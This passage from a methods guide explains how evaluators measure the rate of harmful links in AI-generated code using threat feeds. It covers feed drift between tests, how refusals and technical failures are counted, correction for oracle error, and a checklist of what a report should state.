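Earlier tests can change the feed too. MetaMask added 62 scam domains to its list after Chen and colleagues reported them. An unchanged model tested against the list before and after this addition could have seemed to get worse. If the AI company sees the reports and blocks those domains, the model can instead seem to get better than it has, because it improves more on the test than on other scams. Evaluators can protect later tests by keeping some prompts private and marking every link that they or others have reported.

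When a detector shuts down, a rule that counts a threat if any detector flags it will miss the threats that only that detector would have found. An evaluator who has kept each detector's verdicts separately can recalculate the old rate without the closed detector. Otherwise, the rates from before and after the shutdown aren't comparable.

### Refusals and missing answers

The corrected rate also depends on how evaluators count prompts that produced nothing to look up. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 prompts. The AI system answers 700 with code and refuses 200, and the other 100 fail because of technical errors. The oracle flags 42 of the 700 answers.

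| Denominator | Apparent rate |
|---|---:|
| All 1,000 prompts | 4.2% |
| Answers and refusals (900) | 4.7% |
| Answers only (700) | 6.0% |

A refusal is a known result that gives the user no harmful link, so it belongs in the denominator when measuring how often requests lead to harm. With a technical failure, nobody knows what the system would have written. Counting the 100 failures as harmless gives a harm rate of 4.2%, and counting them all as harmful gives 14.2%. Resending those prompts is usually the best solution.

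If some answers are still missing, the evaluator can check whether they are mostly of one kind. Long coding tasks may time out more often than short ones and may also contain more links. Giving the completed long tasks extra weight can correct for this. Edwards and colleagues made the same kind of correction for 19 women who had refused the HIV test, using details such as age and education, and this moved the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The method assumes that, within each group, the missing cases are like the others.

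The correction also needs to come before refusals are included in the rate, because a refusal contains no links and the oracle can't flag it by mistake. With 60% recall and 98% specificity, correcting the 6.0% rate among answers gives 6.9%, or about 48 harmful answers, which is 5.4% of the 900 answers and refusals. Applying the formula directly to the uncorrected 4.7% rate for all 900 gives 4.6%, which is too low because the formula subtracts false alarms for the refusals too.

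Failed lookups need the same care. If a feed's server returns an error, the evaluator should try again before counting the result as missing.

### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for studies that use AI judges, and most of it applies to threat feeds. A report on harmful links or files needs to state at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Definition and unit | What counted as harmful, and whether the rate is per answer, link, domain or file |
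| Prompts | Where they came from, how the evaluator selected them, and which feed supplied any seed URLs |
| Feeds | Each feed's name, version or download date, and interface, and whether matching was by URL or domain |
| Lookup times | The delay between each output and its lookups |
| Combination rule | How many flags were enough, from which vendors, and the rate under other thresholds |
| Missing results | The number of refusals, technical failures and failed lookups, and how the rate treats them |
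| Audit | How many flagged and unflagged items reviewers checked for each model, how many were harmful, and how many they couldn't judge |
| Rates | The apparent and corrected rates for each model, the method of correction, and an interval that includes the audit's uncertainty |
| Changes since earlier tests | Feeds added or closed, links already reported, and results for old outputs looked up again |

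If there was no audit, the report should give bounds and the assumptions behind them in place of a corrected rate.

Most of this fits in a few sentences. For example, the main result of the 10,000-URL audit could be written like this, with some details invented: "One week after each output, we looked up the full URL in Safe Browsing and URLhaus and counted it as flagged if either feed flagged it. The feeds flagged 2.0% of the URLs. Reviewers who had not seen the feeds' verdicts judged 90 of 100 flagged URLs and 5 of 500 unflagged ones to be harmful. After correcting for the feeds' errors, we estimate that 2.8% of the URLs were harmful, with a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 4.1%."
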